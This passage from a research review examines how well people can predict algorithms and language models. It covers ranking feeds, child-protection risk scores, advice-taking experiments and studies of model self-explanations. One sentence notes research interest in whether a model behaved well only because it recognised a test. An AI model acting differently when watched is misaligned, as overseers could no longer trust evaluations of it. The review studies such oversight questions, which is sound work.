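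Other correlations, such as the one between writing quality and low toxicity, are less accidental. In 85% of the pairs used for the writing-quality algorithm, the better-written post was less toxic. A participant who always chose the less toxic post could therefore have scored about 85% without considering writing quality. This may explain why people predicted this algorithm well even though unusually few of them fully described its rule.

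Correlations also affected an earlier version of the experiment, which included an algorithm that divided likes by views. The researchers had classified it as not compact, yet people predicted it significantly better than chance. The researchers simulated the wrong rules that participants had described and found that these could explain the result. In a follow-up, they chose posts for which those rules no longer worked, and accuracy fell. They left this algorithm out of the final study, partly because of the correlations and partly because they weren't sure that using two features made it not compact.

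Popowski and colleagues report all of this, but their claim is about prediction, and people who use a real system can benefit from its correlations every day. Removing the correlations is better suited to testing whether people know the rule. The results better support the weaker claim that people predict well when a simple idea available to them gives nearly the same order as the algorithm and they think of that idea. People can miss such an idea. Ranking by retweets gave the same order as the formula of likes, retweets and views for 82% of pairs, but people predicting that formula's rankings got less than 62% of pairs right on average.

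The claim that the conditions are sufficient is nearly true by definition. If a person has found the concept, and applying it gives the same answers as the algorithm, the person's predictions must be right. Popowski and colleagues say that predictability follows "by construction". They suggest measuring alignment by asking users to judge posts on the concept and counting how often the algorithm agrees. With pairs of posts, this would be the prediction test, except that users would be told the concept. The result would be the upper limit on accuracy for anyone who predicts from that concept.

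The experiment provides evidence about how many people will discover a concept within a few minutes and how far accuracy will fall when one condition fails, neither of which follows from the definitions. This evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured the conditions independently. They classified the algorithms by their own arguments, after two earlier studies, and they acknowledge that there is no clear line between compact and not compact. They propose measuring availability by asking people who have seen a feed to list the rules that might have produced it, and compactness by the length of the shortest complete description of the rule.

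The test was also easy because people only had to choose between two posts, one from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. If a person's impressions of the posts correlated with the algorithm's scores at 0.5, and both followed a bell curve, the person would order about 90% of such pairs correctly, compared with 67% of randomly chosen pairs. If the person instead had to estimate the score itself from these impressions, their average error would be at best 13% smaller than if they always guessed the average score. People could therefore reach 85% accuracy in this experiment while knowing the algorithm only roughly. Those who reached only 54% on such easy pairs had learned almost nothing.

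### Shared judgement and shared errors

A person who knows that a feed ranks by toxicity can predict its ranking of two posts by asking which seems more toxic. This projection works because the algorithm's toxicity ratings are similar to the person's own. If the researchers had also asked participants to rate the posts for toxicity, those ratings would probably have matched the algorithm's ranking almost as often as the participants' predictions did.

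Participants still had to discover that toxicity was the criterion. A person who knows the criterion can object to it, which is one part of oversight, but this knowledge helps much less with finding posts that the algorithm has misjudged. For instance, GPT-4o rated whether a post presented itself as factual, not whether it was true. If a platform used this ranking to promote accurate posts, a reader who believed a false post that was presented as fact would correctly predict its high rank and see nothing wrong with it.

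The conflict can be stated exactly for yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a person and a model are wrong equally often, and write $k$ for the share of cases in which the model is wrong and the person is right. There must then be an equal share in which only the person is wrong, so they disagree on $2k$ of all cases:

$$\text{match between own judgement and model} = 1 - 2k$$

For example, a person and a model might each be wrong on 10 cases in 100. If they share eight of these errors, they agree 96% of the time, but the person can use their own judgement to catch only two of the model's errors. If they share only two errors, they agree 84% of the time, and the person can catch eight. People who use their own judgement to predict a model therefore predict it best when that judgement is least useful for checking it. This conflict doesn't arise for someone who has learned how the model differs from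 them.

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to decision aids that make different errors. They first had 305 people answer questions to find out which ones most people got wrong. The questions asked whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. They then built artificial decision aids that were equally accurate. One kind was wrong on the questions people found hardest, another was wrong on those people found easiest, and a third made errors at random.

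In the main experiment, 596 people answered each question, saw the aid's advice, and could then change their answer. Their first answers matched the aid with human-like errors 74% of the time and the aid with the opposite errors 43% of the time. They rated the aid with human-like errors 0.6 points more predictable on a five-point scale. When an aid disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it made human-like errors and 26% of the time if it made the opposite errors.

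People followed the human-like aid more often even when it was wrong. The published regression implies that when this aid wrongly contradicted a correct answer, people switched to the wrong one about 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the aid with the opposite errors. However, the human-like aid gave its bad advice on hard questions, where people were probably less sure of themselves. This also meant it could do little to help them on those questions. The aid with the opposite errors raised accuracy slightly more overall, although people ignored much of its good advice.

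Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people how predictable the aids seemed but did not ask them to predict the aids' advice. People would plausibly have predicted the human-like aid's advice more accurately, and the researchers suggest testing this.

Newer work suggests that people share many errors with real AI systems too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's errors were positively correlated with language models' errors in forecasting and in predicting the results of social-science studies. Prompts meant to reverse this worked in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and combining their answers improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. Assistance may not help people find these cases. In *Towards Human-AI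 Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that the kinds of assistance they tested made people correct the AI's errors less often, even when overall accuracy rose.

### A risk score built from hundreds of records

The three conditions also suggest what staff at a child-protection agency could learn about a risk score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a score from 1 to 20 in a Colorado county. Like the score in Allegheny County, it estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. An automatic procedure selected the model's features from several hundred candidates. Workers knew what kinds of records went into the score but received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

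Staff could look up nearly all the information behind the score, but the developers do not disclose which features the procedure selected. The score does not use the current allegation, but the team heard the full account of the call just before looking at the score, so the allegation was what they were most likely to have in mind. Participants in the feed experiment made a similar mistake when they assumed that the visible numbers of likes and replies must matter.

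The score may be simpler than its hundreds of features suggest. According to its developers, most of its predictive power comes from a household's past involvement with the agency. An experienced worker might therefore predict the score fairly well by judging whether the household has a long history with the agency, even though that isn't the rule. The Allegheny data system holds a wider range of records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a county description of records linked from 21 sources. A worker may see both jail bookings and drug treatment as signs of a troubled family, but the two are not necessarily correlated.

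Allegheny County's tool for assessing people who need housing more clearly lacks compactness. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), it uses three models to estimate a person's chances of a jail stay, a hospital stay for a behavioural health problem, and four or more emergency-room visits within a year. Someone with a high risk of one may have a low risk of the others, and no familiar concept covers all three.

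It is doubtful that workers' judgments align with any of these scores. A worker who has found the right idea must also give each record about the same weight as the model does, and must think about the event the model predicts. The hotline screeners often thought about a child's immediate safety instead.

This suggests that workers could usually tell that a family with a long history will score higher than one with none, but would struggle to tell a family scoring 11 from one scoring 13. They would look very skilled on a test like that of Popowski and colleagues, with pairs from the two ends of the scale, but much less skilled on a test that asked them to name the score. No published study seems to have given child-protection workers either test.

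To test whether access to the score helped children, Grimon and Mills ran a trial with 4,681 children and randomly chose the families whose scores the teams could see. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access. The teams' notes suggest that seeing the score led them to pay attention to information it didn't contain, such as family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills did not measure whether workers could predict the score. Workers may not need to predict it to use it this way, because they can know that it leaves out the current allegation without being able to predict any family's score.

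## Whether practice makes novices better users of a risk score

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether novices can learn through practice to combine a model's prediction with information the model leaves out. In a randomized online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI model's help, and came to disagree with the model in patterns like those of experienced workers. It is harder to say whether their decisions improved, because later events often don't show whether the model or the person was right.

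### Reliance when no outcome settles who was right

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by comparing each decision with a known answer. This worked for the apartments because the model and the people were both estimating the sale price. Kawakami and colleagues point out that social work, criminal justice and healthcare often have no recorded answer that fits both the model's target and the worker's goals.

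Suppose the worker in the invented call about the crying children overrules the score of 9 and sends someone. The family gets help, and no judge removes a child in the next two years. The low score then counts as correct, but the visit may be why the children stayed at home. A record of removals also doesn't show whether the children were safe that evening.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) names three features of real workplaces that few experiments had studied. People have information that the model lacks, such as a neighbour's tone of voice. The label may be a poor measure of what matters, as when a child is harmed but no court hears of it. Decisions also have good and bad effects that the label leaves out, such as the distress an investigation causes a family.

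Kawakami and colleagues therefore propose judging how people use a model, not how often their decisions match a label. They call good use "critical use", which means weighing the model's prediction against knowledge the model lacks. This depends on knowing what information the model uses rather than on being able to predict its score. The hotline worker uses the score critically by raising the estimate because the family has just moved and the software has no access to other counties' records. Raising it because of the old report would be a mistake, since the score already reflects that report.

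The definition doesn't specify how much weight the extra knowledge deserves, for instance whether a recent move is worth two points or ten. People in the apartment experiments had plausible reasons to adjust the model's prices, but would have been more accurate if they had adjusted less. Researchers who judge only the reasoning can approve a well-argued mistake, so they still need some way to check the decisions themselves.

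### What the practised novices did

This kind of practice lets novices make many decisions in a short time without putting any child at risk. It could be valuable to child-protection agencies, which have great difficulty keeping a stable workforce, as Cheng and Chouldechova note. If a short course could replace some of the years that screeners now spend learning on the job, an agency would lose less each time an experienced worker left.

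Kawakami and colleagues also examined participants' stated reasons for their decisions. Participants used the written story of each case, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on the model. This fits the researchers' definition of critical use and resembles some of the overrides that screeners in Allegheny County described. But people can describe their own decisions incorrectly, as one of those screeners did.

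Both findings concern what people did after seeing the model's prediction, so they don't show whether the practised novices could have predicted it beforehand. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) had earlier sketched a separate exercise for each skill. In one, workers would decide real past cases with the help of a score and receive immediate feedback. In the other, they would guess the score itself, much as the Allegheny screeners did in their bets, and learn how close they had come.

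The 2022 paper is a plan and reports no results for either exercise. It recommends that designers first decide what people should be able to do, then how to test it, and then what to teach. By this standard, an agency should have staff practise guessing scores only if it can say what the skill is for. An experiment could give each exercise to a separate group and then test both groups on both skills. If practice at guessing scores made people no better at deciding when to depart from them, that practice would be hard to justify as preparation for oversight.

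### Whether resembling experts means deciding better

Without a reliable outcome label, an obvious standard is to compare novices with experienced workers. Allegheny staff often investigated families whose risk the faulty tool had understated. Senior and junior staff did not clearly differ in this, so the data don't show that experience was the reason.

The resemblance would be much stronger evidence that novices had learned what experienced workers know if both groups overruled the model on the same reports than if they only overruled it equally often. Suppose experienced workers overrule a model on 30 reports in 100, and a novice overrules it on 30 chosen at random. Their rates are the same, but on average only nine of the novice's 30 reports are ones that the experienced workers also overruled.

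Even a close match is only as good as the experts' own decisions, and studies disagree about how accurate child-protection workers are. Wilkins (2024), in *Improving the accuracy of social work judgements*, reviews several of them:

- A study of 129 decisions in New Jersey on whether maltreatment had occurred judged only 42% of them accurate.
- A study of 4,000 similar decisions in the United States gave figures between 73.5% and 87.2%. These seem to measure how well caseworkers' judgements of risk, harm and evidence predicted the final decision, and workers can be consistent without being right.
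- A British study followed 138 cases of children who went home from foster care, and found that 59% suffered maltreatment again within five years. Its authors took this as a sign of inaccurate judgement, although a reasonable decision can also turn out badly.

In other fields, experts sometimes make worse use of a model than lay people do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a correct label without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 20.6% of the time and lay participants 13.4%. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors seem to have made less use of good advice. Appropriate reliance also requires rejecting bad advice, and people who resist good advice may also resist bad advice. But novices trained to disagree with the AI as these tutors did would reject more of its correct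 answers.

Experts also have reasons for disagreeing with the model that novices should not copy, such as the Allegheny staff's concern about caseworkers' workload. Novices in an online experiment have no colleagues whose workload they could affect, so if they overrule the model on the same cases as the staff, their reasons may be different.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by deliberately altering some scores in the practice material, as the fault in Allegheny County did by accident. They would know which scores were wrong without waiting for an outcome, and could compare how many altered scores trained and untrained novices overruled. They would also have to compare how many unaltered scores each group overruled, because a novice who overruled every score would catch all the altered ones.

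### How repeated advice changes people's own estimates

Working with a score may also change how people judge a case before they see its score. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, measured this with 1,096 online workers in the United States. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 criminal defendants, which listed seven features such as age, type of offence and earlier arrests. Participants estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

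Participants always gave their own estimate first. Depending on their group, they might then see an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. They were never told what the defendants had really done. All groups had the same information when they made their first estimates, so differences between groups in these estimates reflect what people had learned from advice on earlier defendants.

One group received no advice, another received it for every defendant, and a third received it for defendants chosen at random. The fourth received it only in cases that a second model selected because the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the participant. The fifth received it only when the researchers knew, in hindsight, that it was closer than the participant's estimate to what the defendant had done. The last row gives one minus the average squared error of the final estimates, so higher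 is better.

| | No advice | Always | Random | Selected | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 258 | 220 | 200 | 218 | 200 |
| Cases with advice | 0% | 100% | 25% | 37% | 39% |
| Advice more accurate than the first estimate, when shown | – | 42% | 52% | 65% | 100% |
| First estimate at least as accurate as the algorithm's | 52.5% | 58.0% | 56.8% | 62.5% | 60.6% |
| Distance between the distributions of first estimates and algorithm's estimates (0 = identical) | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
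| Final score | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.825 |

People who always saw the advice began to give estimates like the algorithm's. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, because its training discouraged extreme values. People without advice gave zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those who saw selected advice did so in 11.0% of their first estimates. Among people who always saw advice, the figure for first estimates was only 2.2%.

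This is the reverse of projection, and the pilot for the third apartment experiment showed a similar effect. But the figures describe the spread of people's estimates, not how closely each one matched the algorithm's estimate for the same defendant. Someone who stopped saying "zero" would bring the two distributions closer without getting any better at telling which defendants the algorithm rates as risky. The constantly advised group may have learned little more than the range of the algorithm's estimates.

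Noti and Chen treat the zeros as a human strength that people lost when they always received advice, because people were more accurate than usual when they gave a zero. However, very low-risk defendants are easy cases, so people would do better than usual on them even without special insight. Neither people nor the algorithm was clearly more accurate on those defendants, since which did better depended on the scoring rule.

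Noti and Chen's main measure of learning also rewards imitation. A first estimate counts as a success if it is at least as accurate as the algorithm's, so a participant who always gave the algorithm's number would succeed on every case without knowing anything more about defendants. When Noti and Chen compared first estimates with what the defendants had done, only the groups with selected or hindsight advice scored better than the group without advice on both scoring rules. Only the hindsight group consistently improved over the 50 cases.

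The hindsight group probably improved because the advice revealed the outcome. These participants saw the algorithm's advice only when it was closer to the truth than their own estimate. If a participant said 20% and then saw advice of 40%, the defendant must have violated the terms of release. Advice below the participant's estimate meant that the defendant had complied. The advice therefore indirectly revealed the true outcome for 39% of defendants, although participants read only that their estimate was "likely to have high error". Selected advice gave a weaker signal of the outcome.

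About three in ten defendants violated their terms, so a person who answered 30% every time would have scored between 0.78 and 0.79. That is about as good as the final score of the group with selected advice and slightly better than that of the group that always saw advice. The algorithm scored only about 0.80, so the descriptions contained little information about who would violate, and people could learn little from practice.

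Constant advice also influenced each decision less than occasional advice did. People who always saw it moved about 32% of the way from their first estimate to the algorithm's, while those who saw it less often moved 77% to 81% of the way. Within the random group, people who received less advice followed it more. Noti and Chen suspect that people grow used to constant advice. But people in the random group saw advice only when their estimate differed from the algorithm's, so those who often agreed with the algorithm received less of it, and they may have been readier to accept it. The groups with occasional advice also had a slightly different screen, which prompted them to accept the advice or edit their answer.

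### Feedback from the model and feedback from the world

A model's output is much more consistent feedback than outcomes are, because the same case normally gets the same score. Even if an algorithm correctly rates ten defendants at a 30% risk, about three of them will violate their terms and the rest won't. If defendants with that rating actually violated 40% of the time, a person would need to record outcomes for about 170 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Someone who sees fifty practice cases with different ratings can't detect an error of that size, but they can notice that the algorithm never gives a rating of zero. This helps explain why people learn to give ratings similar to a model's before they learn to correct its errors.

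Feedback on individual outcomes can also mislead. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that such feedback generally raised people's trust in an accurate AI and improved their performance over time. But after they followed the AI on a case where they would have done better alone, they trusted it less and made larger errors on the next case. The analysis was exploratory, but people apparently treated one bad result as evidence about the next case, although the AI was still more accurate than they were on average.

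Few experiments have given people outcomes to learn from. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people deciding with AI, only six of which did so. It also reanalyses earlier experiments for synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Explanations increased synergy mainly when people could also learn how reliable the AI was. The experiments being compared may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that one reason explanations so often fail to help is that people who never learn when an AI was wrong can't find out which explanations accompany its mistakes.

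In child protection, both kinds of feedback are unsatisfactory. Feedback from outcomes comes late, and the outcomes depend partly on what the worker decided. Feedback from the model would teach workers to agree with it, and Kawakami and colleagues warned in their 2022 plan that measuring workers against the model's own target assumes they should learn to act as it does. They planned to develop other measures with the workers. Experienced workers could also give feedback on the reasons for a decision, which would suit the idea of critical use but would pass on their own mistakes.

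Tutorials avoid some of these problems by teaching people before they start. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) worked on "model-driven" tutorials, which use a model to teach people the task it performs. Noti and Chen cite their work among several studies in which people helped by an algorithm still did worse than the algorithm alone. Other training, such as an onboarding method that MIT News described in 2022, shows people where a model tends to be right or wrong.

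### New cases, later tests and changed models

Practice in these experiments was short. Depending on the experiment, participants saw ten practice apartments, ten pairs of posts, 20 curves or 50 defendants, and the researchers tested them in the same session. Noti and Chen's sessions lasted about 22 minutes on average. None of these experiments shows what people remember a week or more later.

These studies do show that some learning carries over to new cases of the same kind. Popowski and colleagues tested people on new posts, and Baer and colleagues tested them on new curves. Noti and Chen's participants each saw a series of different defendants, so their changed first estimates also concerned new cases. But the new cases came from the same collection as the practice cases, in the same format, and the algorithm stayed the same. Learning to predict one algorithm's ranking of political posts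 is little evidence that a person could predict a different algorithm or use a risk score well.

To find out what people retain when the advice stops, researchers need a group that receives AI help only during training. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes help during training, during the task, and during both. Its hypothesis is that people with help in both phases will do better than those with help only in training, because learners who understand the task more accurately can better evaluate each AI prediction. Noti and Chen's results suggest a possible complication. If training with an AI also makes people's own judgements more like the AI's, they may understand the task better but have less independent knowledge to correct the AI.

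To separate these two effects, researchers would need data on each person's first estimate, the AI's output and the final decision for every case, in the order they occurred. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* notes that few such records are public and calls on researchers to share them. Noti and Chen have published theirs.

Long retention isn't always desirable either, because agencies revise their models. Some Allegheny screeners remembered their lessons well but still described the tool as it had been before the county changed it in 2018. A course on a risk score would therefore need a short refresher after every revision, with practice on cases that the old and new versions score differently.

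## Predicting the answers of language models

The hotline's risk score can take only twenty values, whereas a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written request, can return almost any text. This makes it hard to say when a prediction is correct. If someone predicts how a model will summarise a report, the predicted and actual summaries will almost certainly differ in wording even when they make the same points. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* proposes showing people the model's real output among several fakes and asking them to pick it out. Most researchers avoid the problem by using questions whose answer is yes or no, one of a few options, or a short fact.

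Small changes in wording can also change the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe how Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, explained a short program, part of which picked a random number using two inputs named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which does not change what the program does, the model made this mistake in only one of 30.

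Karvonen and colleagues needed 30 responses because the same request can produce a different answer each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations of its answers can also vary from run to run. If a model answers yes to a question in 70% of runs, nobody can predict its individual answers to that question with more than 70% accuracy in the long run.

Developers also replace language models often, so both users' expectations and research findings can go out of date. The main studies in which people made the predictions used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence about people's habits than about current models.

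As with a risk score, predicting what a language model will say is a different skill from predicting whether it will be right. A person can be confident that a model will multiply two six-digit numbers correctly without knowing the product. People often ask language models about things they don't know, and then they can only decide whether to use the answer by predicting whether it is right.

### Generalising from one answer to another

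Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024) studied how seeing one answer changes people's expectations about others. In an online survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

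Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom is unlikely to change what people expect of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of the pairs it selected in the next stage.

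They then tested BERT on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT gave the higher probability to the pair that did 81% of the time. A formula that used only whether the first answer was correct did so 60% of the time. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT also predicted that people are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%).

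These habits can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and gets correct answers every time. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If there are equally many questions on each, a third of the answers will then be wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

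To look for this effect in real models, the researchers combined BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. Write $b$ for the believed probability that an answer is right, and let $y$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

With weight $\alpha$, using a wrong answer is $\alpha$ times as bad as passing up a right one. A user should then rely on the model only when $b$, the probability that the answer is right, is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them to between 0 and 1. Three of the eight models show the pattern.

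| Confidence needed to use the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The design may explain this, because BERT's predictions depended only on the two questions and on whether the first answer was right. A model that is right more often therefore raises people's expectations more often, including for questions it then gets wrong.

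The reversal is weak evidence, because the scores at 99% differ by about one hundredth and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The level of the scores is more informative, because at this threshold they depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. They imply that people would give those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, so people would be about as confident in GPT-4's mistakes as in those of Alpaca, a far weaker model.

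Survey participants didn't choose tasks for a model, and they made each estimate after seeing a single answer, while regular users see many. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people who see mostly right answers would have even less reason to expect the remaining errors.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people assume that the tasks they find difficult are also difficult for AI. People who assume this are projecting a task's difficulty onto the AI, rather than their own answer. The study used 414 maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT's success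 rate was unrelated to how difficult a problem was for people.

In one experiment, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, and 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. Participants expected less of ChatGPT on problems that were harder for people, although their expectations should not have fallen at all. The decline was about half as steep as it was for predictions about a person. Participants also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

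Dreyfuss and Raux explain this by supposing that people assume an AI has a general level of ability, as they might assume of a pupil. People would then take failure on an easy problem as a sign of low ability and success on a hard one as a sign of high ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* similarly found that people expected each of several other AI agents to have highly correlated abilities, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

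Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 maths problems one at a time to either a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had solved the problem. Each problem had a blue or green label marking its type. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so it was best to assign blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

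At the end, participants chose who would handle a final batch of each type. Among those whose AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% chose the AI for both types and 55% made the best choice. Among the others, who saw the AI presented as a neutral "black box", 15% chose it for both types and 73% made the best choice. The presentations differed in several ways, so it is unclear which feature mattered.

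Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a recommendation for baby food. Neither answers the question, but the first is the kind of misunderstanding a person might have. Other parents had rated the two kinds of failure as equally useless. Participants who saw the stranger kind lost more confidence in Dewey, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the other kind. Their reaction would make sense if a human adviser had given such answers, but Dewey still gives useful answers to most questions.

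### What readers infer from the wording of an answer

Most users decide whether a language model is right by judging its answer after reading it, rather than by predicting it in advance. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Researchers can calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text, but users normally see only the written answer.

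In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for it 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models.

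The overestimate may differ in size in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most readers also had no special knowledge of the topics.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Readers sensibly gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure". But they also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To simulate a system that sounds only as certain as its internal probabilities justify, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched those probabilities. Readers' estimates were more accurate in these cases, though still less accurate than the model's own.

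Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Suspecting an error did little to help people who didn't know the right answer. Across these experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercially available models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. Even a model that reported its confidence faithfully would therefore mislead users about how likely its answers to hard questions are to be correct.

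### Using a model's explanation to predict its next answer

Language models can explain their answers in plain words, which might help people predict how a model will answer a related question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested this by counterfactual simulation. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork.

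A person who reads this explanation then has to predict GPT-4's answer to an altered question about whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca. The explanation implies another yes, but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was sensible and relevant, but it misled anyone who used it to predict GPT-4's answers to questions about pork.

The study covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, online workers who had passed a qualifying test correctly inferred the models' answers 77% to 84% of the time, counting only altered questions to which the explanation implied an answer. The explanations implied no answer to about 40% of the altered questions, even though the language models that wrote those questions had been told to make them relevant. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with how well it predicted the model's answers.

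Nobody in that study predicted the answers without an explanation, so the results don't show how much the explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a test with and without explanations, using 28 volunteers and GPT-4. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first seeing only its answer to the original question and later seeing its explanation too. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

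The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also answered the altered question. At other times they led people away from a correct first guess. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The volunteers did worst on questions that changed a premise, such as replacing a king of France with a president. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

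### Newer tests with models as predictors

Newer studies mostly use other language models to make the predictions, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These were recent when the paper came out in February 2026, but their developers have since released newer ones.

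One of the tasks was to judge from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The altered question described another patient from the same data who differed in at most two features, such as age. Five language models predicted the second answer, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The researchers then calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation had achieved:

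$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is one third. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. However, 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do when going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

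A model's own explanations were more helpful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were more capable. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's explanation draws on information that an outside observer doesn't have. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other could predict its own. Both results may hold, since the first concerns written explanations, mostly from much larger models, and the second concerns trained yes-or-no predictions.

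Researchers can also ask a model what change to the input would alter its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to name changes so large that they are bound to work, such as describing a completely different patient. These answers are correct but reveal little about which parts of the input mattered. The smaller changes that models named often failed to alter the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often name changes that work. However, one way of prompting produced smaller changes that looked more sensible to people but worked less often.

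Anyone who can use the model can run the altered question, and Karvonen and colleagues say that predicting its answer is of no use in itself. They regard such prediction tests as practice for questions that rerunning the model cannot settle, such as whether it behaved well because it had recognised a test. In their tests, three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help the main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, improve on its predictions from the conversation alone. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

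### What model predictors can show about people

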